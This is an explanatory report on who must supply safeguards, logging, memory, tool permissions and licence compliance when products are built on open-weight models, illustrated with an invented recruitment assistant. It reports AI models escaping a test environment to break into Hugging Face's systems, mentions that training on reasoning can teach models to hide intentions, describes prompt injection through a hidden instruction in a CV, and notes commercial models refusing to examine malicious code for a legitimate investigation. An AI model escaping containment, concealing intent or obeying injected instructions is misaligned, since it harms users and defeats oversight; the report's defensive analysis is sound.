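# Responsibility for safety, memory and security in products built on released model weights

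## What are released model weights, and who turns them into products?

To generate text with a large language model, software converts the input into numbers, combines them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and calculates the next fragment of text from the result. The model's developer, the organisation that trains it, sets the weights by adjusting them step by step over an enormous body of text. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the weights as the component that matters most for governance, because they contain the result of this costly training and anyone who has them can adapt the model.

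Customers can use OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models only as hosted services, sending requests over the internet and getting answers back. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts a timeline of such models with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, and its 2026 entries all come from Chinese developers. Companies choose open-weight models partly on price. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that companies can also train them further for a particular task and keep confidential data on their own systems. A company that chooses an open-weight model takes on work that the operator of a hosted service would otherwise do, and several other organisations may handle the model before it reaches a user.

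### What a release contains

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is a good example. Moonshot released its weights on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). At four bits per weight, the format NVIDIA (2026) lists in its documentation for the model, the files take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. That is far too large for an ordinary office computer, although other developers release models small enough for a laptop or phone.

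The parameter files hold the weights. Kimi K3's use the safetensors format, which stores numbers and no executable code. A configuration file records the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, which the software needs to arrange the numbers into a working model. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, which for Kimi K3 come from a vocabulary of about 160,000. The chat template is a formatting rule that marks where standing instructions end, where the user's message begins and where a tool's result belongs. Small departures from the expected format can matter. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on conversations that kept the model's earlier reasoning, so a product has to send each previous reply back to the model in full, including the reasoning.

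A release normally comes with a licence and a model card, in which the developer describes the model and its test results. The licence may be a short permissive text or a custom contract with revenue thresholds. Some releases also include program code. Moonshot AI's loading instructions for Kimi K3, for example, turn on a setting that lets code from the download run on the user's machine.

Developers usually don't release the training data. NVIDIA's card for Kimi K3 lists the size of the text and image data, the collection method and the labelling as "undisclosed". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the information about data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Many developers also withhold some or all of their training code. Lambert therefore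 reserves "open source" for models released with weights, data and code, such as the Olmo series from the research institute Ai2, and places NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which come with much of their data, in between. A company that wants to know whether the training data contained real people's CVs, or text that somebody planted there, usually cannot inspect the data and can only test the finished model.

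### What the developer gives up

When a product calls a hosted model, every request goes to the operator's servers. The operator can log or screen the request, suspend the customer's account, correct the model overnight or retire it. A model's developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy. It receives no record of what the copy does, and although it can publish a corrected version, it cannot make anyone install it. Özcan and colleagues add that users can remove the built-in safeguards by further training, at little cost. Downloading also protects the company that builds on the model, because nobody else can alter or withdraw the weights its product uses.

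The hosted and open categories overlap, because a developer can offer the same model both ways. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, to customers of its own service on 23 October 2026. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face, the largest website for storing and distributing models. For just under two weeks, Moonshot could still watch and change the model as OpenAI can with its own.

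After release, a developer has to rely on the safeguards it put in place beforehand. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This has no effect on the copies of Kimi K3 that people had been downloading since July. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it. The bluntest control a developer has is to withhold the weights. Meta does this with Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it keeps proprietary, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

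### The models in use in late 2026

The table below lists the main families. Where the last column has "by", the date is from a source that lists the model, which was released earlier. The source is Hedlin's article for DeepSeek and Qwen, Lambert's lecture for Gemma and Nemotron, and, for Mistral's model, the comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo.

| Developer | Country | Open-weight model | Weights available |
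|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | early November 2026 |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | by September 2026 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | by September 2026 |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | 1 December 2026 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 |
| OpenAI | US | gpt-oss | August 2025 |
| Google | US | Gemma 4 | by October 2026 |
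| NVIDIA | US | Nemotron series | by October 2026 |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 4 | by December 2026 |

Such a list goes out of date quickly. The title of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) was accurate for less than seven weeks, until Amazon released Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Ergo.

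Benchmark scores may somewhat overstate how well open models perform. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Amazon measured 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 71.3% for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses that it had kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6% and Opus 85.3%. Amazon has a product to sell, but its own Ergo scored only 65.4% on the same tasks, so the result does little to serve its interest. A company choosing a model would benefit from testing it on its own work.

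### From developer to user

There can be five other parties between Moonshot and the user. The first is a repository, a site that stores the model's files and lets people download them. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on Hugging Face and on GitCode, a Chinese site. The GitCode page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* links to a third repository, ModelScope. If one site removed the model, the others would still have it.

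A modifier changes the weights. The most common method is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset. Other modifiers merge two models, or quantize one, which means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Moonshot modified its own model in this case, but anyone with enough computing power could have done something similar. Developers often help modifiers. For example, software for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open was ready on the day Meta released it, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

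Few companies can run a model of Kimi K3's size themselves, and many pay a host to do it. Hosts offer the same weights with different limits and terms. Moonshot built the model to take in about a million tokens at once. SiliconFlow's *Kimi-K3* listing offers that full length at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but doesn't offer fine-tuning. Featherless AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) listing gives a limit of 32,000 tokens, about 3% of what the model supports. A product that works well on SiliconFlow could therefore lose most of a long document on Featherless AI. NVIDIA has offered the model on a trial basis since 20 August, and NVIDIA's model card makes users responsible for inputs and outputs and for adding guardrails before deployment.

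The integrator builds the model into a product and connects it to data, tools and users. A deployer is an organisation that uses the finished product in its work, and the user is the person who types the request or reads the result. European law also uses the term "provider" for whoever puts a model or system on the market under its own name. Any of several of these parties could be the provider.

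| Actor | What it controls | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, safety training, timing and terms of release | Its own tests and the traffic on its own service; nothing of a downloaded copy in use |
| Repository | Which files stay available, and what checks they pass | Uploads and download counts |
| Modifier | The changes to the weights | Its own training data and tests, seldom the original data |
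| Host | Serving software, input length, numerical precision, filters, logs | Requests and replies that pass through its servers |
| Integrator | Choice of model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, updates | Product logs, as far as it keeps them and its customers allow |
| Deployer | Who uses the product, for which decisions, with what human review | Results in its own work, rarely anything about the model's training |
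| User | What to ask, and often whether to act on the answer | The output on the screen |

If responsibility should follow control, as some argue, the table is a rough first guide to who is responsible for what. It is rough because one firm may fill several roles. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon developed Ergo, hosts it on its Bedrock cloud service and supports it in Kiro, its own programming tool. This makes Amazon the developer, host and integrator. A customer who uses Ergo through Kiro therefore deals with Amazon for nearly everything in the table, while one who downloads the weights from Hugging Face and runs them on its own hardware deals with Amazon only as the developer.

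### How many products depend on these models

Nobody has counted the products that contain open weights. The available evidence is a survey, some traffic figures and a map of business relationships, each incomplete in a different way.

The survey, which the research firm SlashData ran for Mozilla, found that 79% of developers use open models and 71% use closed ones, with half using both. The shares for open only, both and closed only add up to 100%, so the figures seem to cover only developers who already build with AI models. Open models were used more widely, but among professional developers they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes this gap to tooling, since only 17% of respondents complained about the performance of open models. More of them cited infrastructure costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%),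 all of which a hosted service at least partly handles for its customers. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation, but the answers are consistent with it.

Traffic figures suggest that open-weight models are heavily used. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different hosts, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. However, OpenRouter's customers are people who want to switch between models, and the count leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that a single host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. The Fireworks figure is from the summer and the market is growing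 fast, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the volume is large either way.

The best source on concentration is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers started with 36 model developers and searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for each name together with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". They then used a language model to extract pairs of organisations from more than 13,000 documents, along with the type and direction of each tie. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. The researchers checked a random 50 of these relationships by hand. They confirmed 45 in every detail, found one with the wrong status, and could not check the other four.

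The study measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company has equally many ties and 1 when a single company has them all. For ties involving AI models among 1,204 companies, the coefficient was 0.873, and the best-connected tenth of companies held 84.6% of the ties. By another measure, the ties were as concentrated as if about 28 companies shared them equally. Only ties involving computing hardware were more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.881.

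Searches that begin with 36 names will find most ties around those 36, so the method produces part of the inequality. But Cen and colleagues count public relationships, not money, and they expect that weighting by revenue would show even more concentration. They also report that concentration is rising, citing increases since the end of 2023 in the Gini coefficient, the share of the top tenth and the equivalent number of equal companies. However, an increase in the equivalent number of equal companies means less concentration, so the trend is better described as mixed.

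The map has larger gaps for open weights, and the study probably misses most of the dependence that matters here. It does not separate open models from closed ones. Its searches were in English, and its 36 starting points do not include Moonshot and Zhipu, the developers of Kimi and GLM. Most importantly, a small firm that downloads a model signs no deal and issues no press release, so such a search would not find it.

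In the dataset, the repository Hugging Face supplies 942 organisations directly or through one intermediary, compared with 852 for OpenAI. A problem at Hugging Face could therefore affect many organisations. The dataset includes press reports from July 2026 that unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

### The recruitment assistant

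An invented example can illustrate the division of work. A small software firm wants to sell an assistant to recruitment agencies and to companies that do their own hiring. It downloads an open-weight model small enough to fit on one server, which means accepting somewhat lower quality. According to Mozilla, the best model of that size scores ten points below the leading model on a widely used index. The firm fine-tunes the model on job advertisements, CVs and recruiters' notes, then runs the fine-tuned model on a server that it rents and manages itself.

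The finished assistant reads incoming CVs, summarises them and suggests whom to interview. It stores memories in a database that the firm keeps outside the weights. These include facts about candidates (one withdrew in May, another wants part-time work) and each recruiter's preferences, such as favouring applicants who live near the office. The assistant can also send email from the agency's account to invite candidates to an interview or turn them down.

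The firm is a modifier and an integrator, and also does a host's work. The agencies are deployers, and their recruiters are the users. The model's developer has probably never heard of any of them. The candidates are outside the chain. They accepted no licence, chose no product and may not know that software read their CVs, but a wrong summary or a mistaken rejection would harm them.

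## Which functions of a hosted AI service must the integrator supply?

The recruitment firm now has a fine-tuned model on a rented server, but a hosted AI service includes much more than a model. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it wrote in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that some companies "will need to implement extra safeguards" to reproduce the protections of its own service. The table lists ten functions that hosted services commonly perform and what happens to each when a company downloads the weights instead.

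| Function | What a hosted service does | What comes with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output screening | Checks requests and replies against content rules | The model's trained refusals; separate filters are an optional add-on |
| Abuse monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns across many requests | Nothing |
| User identification and age checks | Requires an account, and sometimes proof of age | Nothing |
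| Rate limits | Caps the number of requests per customer | Nothing |
| Logging | Records requests, replies and errors | Nothing; the software that runs the model may keep technical logs |
| Incident response | Has staff who can block, repair and notify | Nothing, apart from public forums and reporting forms |
| Updates and withdrawal | Replaces or retires the model for everyone at once | New files, if the developer publishes them and the integrator installs them |
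| Conversations and memory | Stores past exchanges and feeds them back to the model | Nothing |
| Tool permissions | Decides which tools the model can use, and on what data | The trained ability to use tools, but no limits on them |
| Human approval | Pauses before an action that matters | At most a trained tendency to ask first |

Where the last column mentions training, the protective behavior is likely but not guaranteed. For example, a model trained to ask before it sends an email will usually ask. The integrator has to write a program that holds every email until somebody clicks a button, regardless of what text the model generates.

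### Screening

Google describes two filters that developers can add to an application. An input classifier checks what the user sends, often to catch attempts to bypass the rules, and an output classifier checks the reply. Google recommends classifiers for all of an application's content policies.

Developers build some protection into the weights by training models to refuse certain requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* card (2026) reports that the company tested its models without filters and found few violations of its policies. Those are the right test conditions for an integrator who plans to add no filters. However, the policies cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexual content, hate speech and harassment. A recruitment assistant is more likely to do harm by revealing a candidate's illness or ranking applicants unfairly, and a filter for hate speech will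 rarely catch either.

For further screening, developers offer guard models, which are separate classifiers that an integrator has to download, run and connect to the product. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* (2025) describes one that can check user inputs, model outputs or both. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard judges texts against a policy that the integrator writes, so the recruitment firm could add a rule about health information. Even the smaller of its two versions has 21 billion parameters. heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model* (2025) says the model's reasoning is likely to slow replies. *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models*, from Cisco, which sells security products, reports inconsistent improvements over the standard models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the classifier's conclusions, so the integrator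 must write the code that holds back a flagged letter.

An integrator may also want different rules from those of a hosted service. According to Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), Hugging Face first tried commercial American models when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's unreleased models. The commercial models refused to examine some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face had a legitimate reason to handle dangerous material, and the absence of a host's filter was an advantage.

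The integrator also needs to screen the model's written reasoning. OpenAI chose not to train objectionable content out of gpt-oss's reasoning, because earlier research suggested that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. As a result, the reasoning can contain false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's policies, and OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. The integrator can still read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, which is one reason OpenAI avoided this training.

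### Accounts, limits and monitoring

A hosted service gives each customer an account, so the operator can connect requests to a person or company and notice patterns among them. With downloaded weights, the integrator must add any such controls, even a password. One of the sample commands on Gemma 4's Hugging Face page starts a server that listens on every network connection of the machine, and the sample request that follows contains no key, so anyone who can reach the server can use the model. Meta's sample command for Muse Glimmer is safer because the server accepts requests only from the same computer. These are quick-start examples, but a hurried developer may well leave them unchanged in a finished product.

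Some developers ask people to identify themselves before downloading a model. The page for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a guard model, requests a full legal name, a date of birth and the name of an organisation. This identifies the person who downloads the files, not the people who later use the product. If a product is open to the public and unsuitable for children, the integrator or deployer has to check ages separately.

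Monitoring for abuse depends on seeing the requests. OpenAI says on its gpt-oss help page that it doesn't receive the data people send to self-hosted copies. It offers a form for reporting content that violates its policies. But a candidate who received an offensive email from the recruitment assistant would have to know that the product contained gpt-oss to use the form, and an agency is unlikely to tell candidates this.

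OpenAI's rate limits don't apply to these copies either, so the server's capacity is the only limit until the integrator sets another. The sample server command in the instructions for Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (August 2026) reserves room for 131,072 tokens and divides it among four simultaneous requests, so each gets 32,768. If a request uses up its share, the server returns no answer and reports no error. If four recruiters upload long applications at the same time, one application could go unanswered without any error message.

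### Logs, faults and updates

Meta warns about that failure because it distorts test scores, "with nothing in the logs to explain it". In a product, the integrator would have to record each request, check that an answer came back, and alert somebody if none did. A useful record also includes the model version, the documents the model received and the tools it used. Otherwise, an agency that gets a complaint has no way to find out what happened.

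OpenAI also limits its help with faults. It refers questions to the Hugging Face community, bugs in its sample code to GitHub, and problems with other software to its maintainers. It does not help debug self-hosted or third-party-hosted installations. A fault may arise from the combination of a model, a chat template and a serving program, so the integrator may have to find the cause before knowing whom to ask.

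The first Muse Glimmer files contained a chat template that could put two conflicting instructions about reasoning effort into the same prompt. Meta published a corrected template and told users who had downloaded the files before the fix to download them again. Anyone who missed the notice and still runs the old files has a working model with this small error.

The model's knowledge goes out of date too. The training data for gpt-oss ends in June 2024, so a recruiter who asks about a professional certificate introduced in 2025 will get a guess unless the product has a search tool. Withdrawing the model is easier because the integrator can switch off its own copy at any time, but the integrator has to find out when there is a reason to do so and have a replacement ready.

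### Conversations, tools and approval

A language model keeps nothing between requests. To continue a conversation, the product must store the earlier messages and send them again, and developers have different rules about what to send. OpenAI tells integrators to remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Google DeepMind gives the same advice for Gemma 4, except while the model is using tools. Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires its earlier reasoning in full. An integrator who changes models may therefore have to change how the product stores conversations. A product that stores more reasoning also stores more of the model's speculation about the people discussed in it.

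A model with persistent memory, which carries information from one session to later ones, also has to determine what it may share and with whom. Meta tested this with the CI Memories benchmark, which includes a violation score where lower is better. Muse Glimmer scored 26.4, compared with 12.1 for Google's Gemma 4 and 53.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6. Gemma also had the lowest coverage score, which apparently measures how much appropriate information a model shares, so its low violation score may partly result from sharing less overall. None of the three models is reliable enough to be the only safeguard against including one candidate's information in an email to another.

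Safety matters more when a model can use tools, and developers increasingly design open models to use them. Meta built Muse Glimmer for agents that run on a user's own computer, and Kitson reports that Meta designed the later Muse Spark Open for agents and programming. Meta says that an agent which manages a schedule and drafts replies "needs deep access to your context". The weights enable the model to request a tool, but the surrounding software carries out the request, so it determines which files the model can read and which messages it can send. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says much of the danger lies in this software. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Hall that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including an agent's permissions and the isolated environment in which it runs.

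In Meta's own tests on a benchmark of prompt injection, where instructions to the model are placed in a document or message, attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Qwen3.6. Meta has no obvious reason to exaggerate these figures, since its own model did worse than Gemma 4. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the recruitment assistant to rank them first. At similar rates, the firm should assume that some attempts will work and restrict what the assistant can do afterwards.

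Human approval is the last check before an action takes effect. Meta's evaluation of Muse Glimmer included the confirmation of irreversible actions, but the model can only generate a request for approval. The product has to hold the action until the recruiter responds and show them enough information to make a sensible decision.

### What developers tell integrators

OpenAI, Meta and Google all tell integrators to add safeguards, but they differ in how firmly and in how much detail. OpenAI is the most direct about the gap between a hosted service and a download. It calls its gpt-oss document a model card instead of its usual "system card" because other organisations will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. It also acknowledges that it loses control of the model on release. In August 2026, a year after the release, its help page listed no successor to gpt-oss apart from the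 two guard models. The page covers support, data and the reporting of harmful content, but has no advice on identifying users, checking ages or requiring human approval.

Meta strongly recommends that companies deploy Muse Glimmer within a larger system with additional guardrails, "not as an endpoint in itself". It leaves integrators to choose guardrails that suit their use and suggests building a test set for that use. Meta tested common applications with filters on Muse Glimmer's inputs and outputs, so a company that leaves the filters out should not expect the same results. Meta's results also can't be compared directly with Google's, which come from models without filters.

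Google DeepMind uses the mildest language, encouraging developers in the Gemma 4 card to add content safeguards suited to their product, protect privacy and monitor continuously for bias through measurements and human review. The card advertises the model's ability to use tools but contains no advice on tool permissions, approval of actions, user accounts, rate limits or incident response. Google also publishes a toolkit with guidance on policies, classifiers and testing. The toolkit concentrates on English text, although Gemma 4 handles images and more than 140 languages. An agency that recruits in Polish would have to do its own testing of the filters in that language.

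| Document | Date | Wording | Functions it covers specifically |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss model card | August 2025 | Some integrators "will need" extra safeguards | Filtering of reasoning, levels of instruction, conversation format |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss help page | August 2026 | Deployments are "self-managed" | Support, data, reporting of content, optional guard models |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer card | August 2026 | "Strongly recommend" additional guardrails | Filters, testing for the intended use |
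| Google DeepMind, Gemma 4 card | 2026 | Developers "are encouraged" to add safeguards | Content filters, privacy, monitoring for bias, conversation format |

These companies are all American, and their advice doesn't apply to Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM. An integrator who chooses one of those models has to consult its developer's documents, because a setting that is correct for one model can be wrong for another, as with Kimi's conversation format.

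### Renting an open model from a host

When an integrator rents the model from a host, the host supplies the functions needed to run a server, but the integrator must still supply those that depend on knowing what the product is for.

DeepInfra, for example, offers Muse Glimmer at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to its *Muse Glimmer 30B* listing. Customers must log in, and they can order a private copy of the service. DeepInfra therefore knows who its customer is and has to measure how much that customer uses. It also takes over the hardware and the serving software, which should spare the customer problems like the divided token limit. But the customer is the recruitment firm, so DeepInfra can't tell one recruiter from another unless the firm identifies them. It also doesn't know whether the text it processes is a rejection letter or something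 trivial.

NVIDIA offers the same model on trial. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer 30B* lists three sets of terms: NVIDIA's trial terms for the service, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement for the model, and the Apache 2.0 licence for the base model that Meta published. When an integrator moves from the trial to its own server, the trial terms no longer apply and it loses whatever the service did for it. NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and, as with Kimi K3, leaves guardrails to the customer, along with safety testing for the intended use. An integrator therefore can't assume that the host has already done the screening.

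With gpt-oss, the host and the integrator can each set rules. OpenAI trained the models to prioritize the system message, which the host can control, over the integrator's instructions, and the integrator's instructions over the user's. A host could forbid certain content for all its customers, and the recruitment firm could add a rule that the assistant must never discuss one candidate with another. But both gpt-oss models generally did worse than OpenAI's closed o4-mini at keeping to this order when a user tried to override it in tests, so neither the host nor the integrator should rely on instructions alone.

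Renting also means that the CVs pass through another company's computers, which many companies choose open weights to avoid. OpenAI states that it doesn't receive users' data, but makes an exception for its "managed hosting partners". The recruitment firm would need to check in the contract whether the host stores requests, for how long, who can read them and whether anyone screens them for abuse. It would also want to know how much notice the host gives before changing or retiring the model.

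### The recruitment assistant, function by function

The firm in the example runs the model itself, so it has no host to share the work with. The agencies can take on some of the functions, and the model's developer has a role in only one.

| Function | Who could perform it | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output screening | The firm, with a guard model and its own rules | Hidden instructions in a CV reach the model, or an email reveals a candidate's illness |
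| Abuse monitoring | The firm, or an agency with access to the logs | A recruiter screens out applicants by ethnic origin for months |
| User identification and age checks | The agency, through staff accounts that the firm connects to the product | A former employee can still read CVs; nobody notices that an applicant for an apprenticeship is a minor |
| Rate limits | The firm | One agency's bulk upload blocks the others, or a software fault sends the same email hundreds of times |
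| Logging | The firm, while the agency records its own decisions | Nobody can reconstruct why a candidate was turned down |
| Incident response | The firm repairs the product; the agency contacts candidates | Candidates never learn that their rejection was a mistake |
| Updates and withdrawal | The developer publishes a correction; the firm tests and installs it | A known fault stays in the product |
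| Conversations and memory | The firm builds the storage; the agency decides what to keep | An outdated note counts against a candidate, or one agency sees another's notes |
| Tool permissions | The firm, with limits that each agency can tighten | The assistant can write to anyone in the agency's address book |
| Human approval | The agency's recruiters, using a step that the firm builds | A mistaken rejection goes out before anybody has read it |

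Several of these functions need both companies. The firm can build an approval button, but it can't make recruiters read the emails before they click it. An agency can investigate a complaint only if the firm kept the logs. The contract between them should therefore name who is responsible for each function.

The firm could also make its task smaller by limiting the assistant to drafting emails, which a recruiter would then send from an ordinary mail program. A successful prompt injection could still distort a ranking but could no longer send anything. The agencies would lose some convenience, but the firm would need much simpler permissions, rate limits and approval steps for email.

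### What integrators do in practice

The best survey of companies that build with open models, which SlashData ran for Mozilla with 1,494 developers in May 2026, measures how often they use the models but doesn't measure how well they protect them. Open models reach production less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributed this to tooling, and SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* similarly attributes it to the burden of running the whole system.

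The figures by company size complicate the explanation that the burden of running the system is the main obstacle to putting open models into production. Among professional developers, the production rate for closed models rises from 54% in businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% in those with more than 1,000, while the rate for open models stays between 53% and 57%. SlashData concludes that money and expertise can't be the obstacle, or large companies would do better with open models. But the burden of running the system should be heaviest for small businesses, and their production rates for open and closed models are almost the same. Small businesses may be renting open models from hosts, or they may be putting products into service without some of the functions in the table, which would make the burden much lighter. The published figures don't show which of these explanations is correct.

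Surveys that do include questions about safeguards tend to come from companies that sell them, and they cover AI in general. Anaconda, which sells software for managing open-source packages, surveyed more than 300 AI practitioners and decision-makers in 2025. Help Net Security's *Bridging the AI model governance gap* reports that the survey found inconsistent monitoring of models. TechTarget's *AI governance gaps slow deployment despite rising investments* (2025), which appears to summarise the same survey, reports that 30% of organisations had no formal drift monitoring. Drift monitoring means checking whether a model's performance changes as the data it receives changes. It would help the recruitment firm notice that rankings had become worse, but not that a recruiter was misusing the product.

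DigiCert, a security company, found that about half of organisations had a formal programme for governing AI, although 90% discussed the subject at executive or board level. eWeek's *AI Governance Gap Widens as Enterprises Report Security Incidents* reports that 47% also told DigiCert they couldn't fully trace AI decisions back to the models and data behind them, a problem directly relevant to logging. But a formal programme doesn't prove that anyone reads the logs, and a small company may have good controls without one.

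Maor (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopting open-weight models are not addressing the risks. DigiCert's and Anaconda's results are consistent with this, but they don't separate companies that run their own models from customers of hosted services, who get several of these functions without building them.

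## What do licences require of integrators, and do the terms survive copying?

Once a company has downloaded the weights, the licence is usually the developer's only legal means of controlling what the company does with the model. It lets the company use, copy and change the weights on certain conditions.

### The main kinds of licence

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT come from ordinary software. They allow almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice and licence text stay with each copy. Some developers write their own licences, which may ban certain uses, require large companies to negotiate a separate agreement, or require products to display the model's name. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, are standard texts that many developers use. They let people use and modify a model but prohibit a list of harmful uses, and these prohibitions also apply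 to modified versions.

Permissive licences are the most common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found them on 61.4% of the top 500 models. Another 17.8% had custom licences with use policies, including Llama's and one of DeepSeek's. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that the permissive share of downloads was falling, mainly because licences with use policies were replacing permissive ones.

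The table compares one licence of each kind. The RAIL example is on an older model, StarCoder, which generates program code.

| Clause | Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) | Kimi K3 License | BigCode OpenRAIL-M (StarCoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | None | No list; use must comply with the law | A list of harmful uses |
| Passing terms on | Licence text goes with every copy | Copyright and permission notice go with every copy | Use restrictions must also bind later users |
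| Attribution | Keep notices, mark changed files | Keep notices; very large products must display "Kimi K3" | Keep notices, mark changed files |
| Warranty | None | None, for the model or its output | None |
| Developer's liability | Excluded as far as the law allows | Excluded | Excluded as far as the law allows |
| Indemnity | Only from a company that offers its own warranty | None | Only from a company that offers its own warranty |

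Kimi K3's licence mostly concerns money. It has a special rule for companies that sell "Model as a Service", meaning access to a model that gives customers meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. If such a company and its affiliates had more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use of Kimi K3, even inside an unrelated product. It does not need the agreement if it gets the model through Moonshot or a certified partner. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, estimates that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds the revenue limit. The recruitment firm would not need an agreement, because the rule excludes finished products that use a model only for specific features.

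The display rule applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. It dates from Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asked whether the rule would cover someone who used Kimi only to clean a dataset for training another model, what counts as a derivative work, and how to count users when a licensee can sublicense the model. The K3 licence keeps the same wording and leaves these questions unresolved.

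A licence's label can be misleading. Moonshot called the K2 licence "modified MIT" but dropped that name for K3 when it added the rule for hosts (Willison, 2026). Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, nevertheless reported that K3 had a modified MIT licence. Licence-scanning software uses ScanCode LicenseDB, whose entry for the K2 licence, *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, categorises it as "Permissive", so a company that checks only the category could miss the display rule. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, describes its M2.7 licence as "MIT-style", but according to BestHub the licence forbids commercial use without prior written permission. The label also matters in Europe, where the AI Act has its own test for a free and open-source licence.

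### The latest releases

Google has simplified its terms. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier Gemma models, required anyone who passed on a model to make Google's use restrictions "an enforceable provision" of their own agreements. The recruitment firm would have had to write those restrictions into its contract with every agency. *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a switch to Apache 2.0. A firm that runs Gemma 4 on its own server and never hands over the weights has almost no conditions to meet.

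Meta licenses its small Muse Glimmer model under Apache 2.0 and the larger Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License. Meta says the new licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some can't. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has its own licence, which Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists as "kimi-k3.1-pro", so a company upgrading from Kimi K3 should read the terms again.

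Qwen's and DeepSeek's licence terms have varied from model to model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) lists the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, but the 3-billion version under a research licence for non-commercial use. A small firm could choose that version because it runs on cheap hardware, then find that it can't sell the product. DeepSeek released its V3 model under the plain MIT licence, according to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, but it has also used a custom licence with a use policy. An integrator that wants Qwen3.8 or DeepSeek V4.1-Flash should check the licence file in that exact download.

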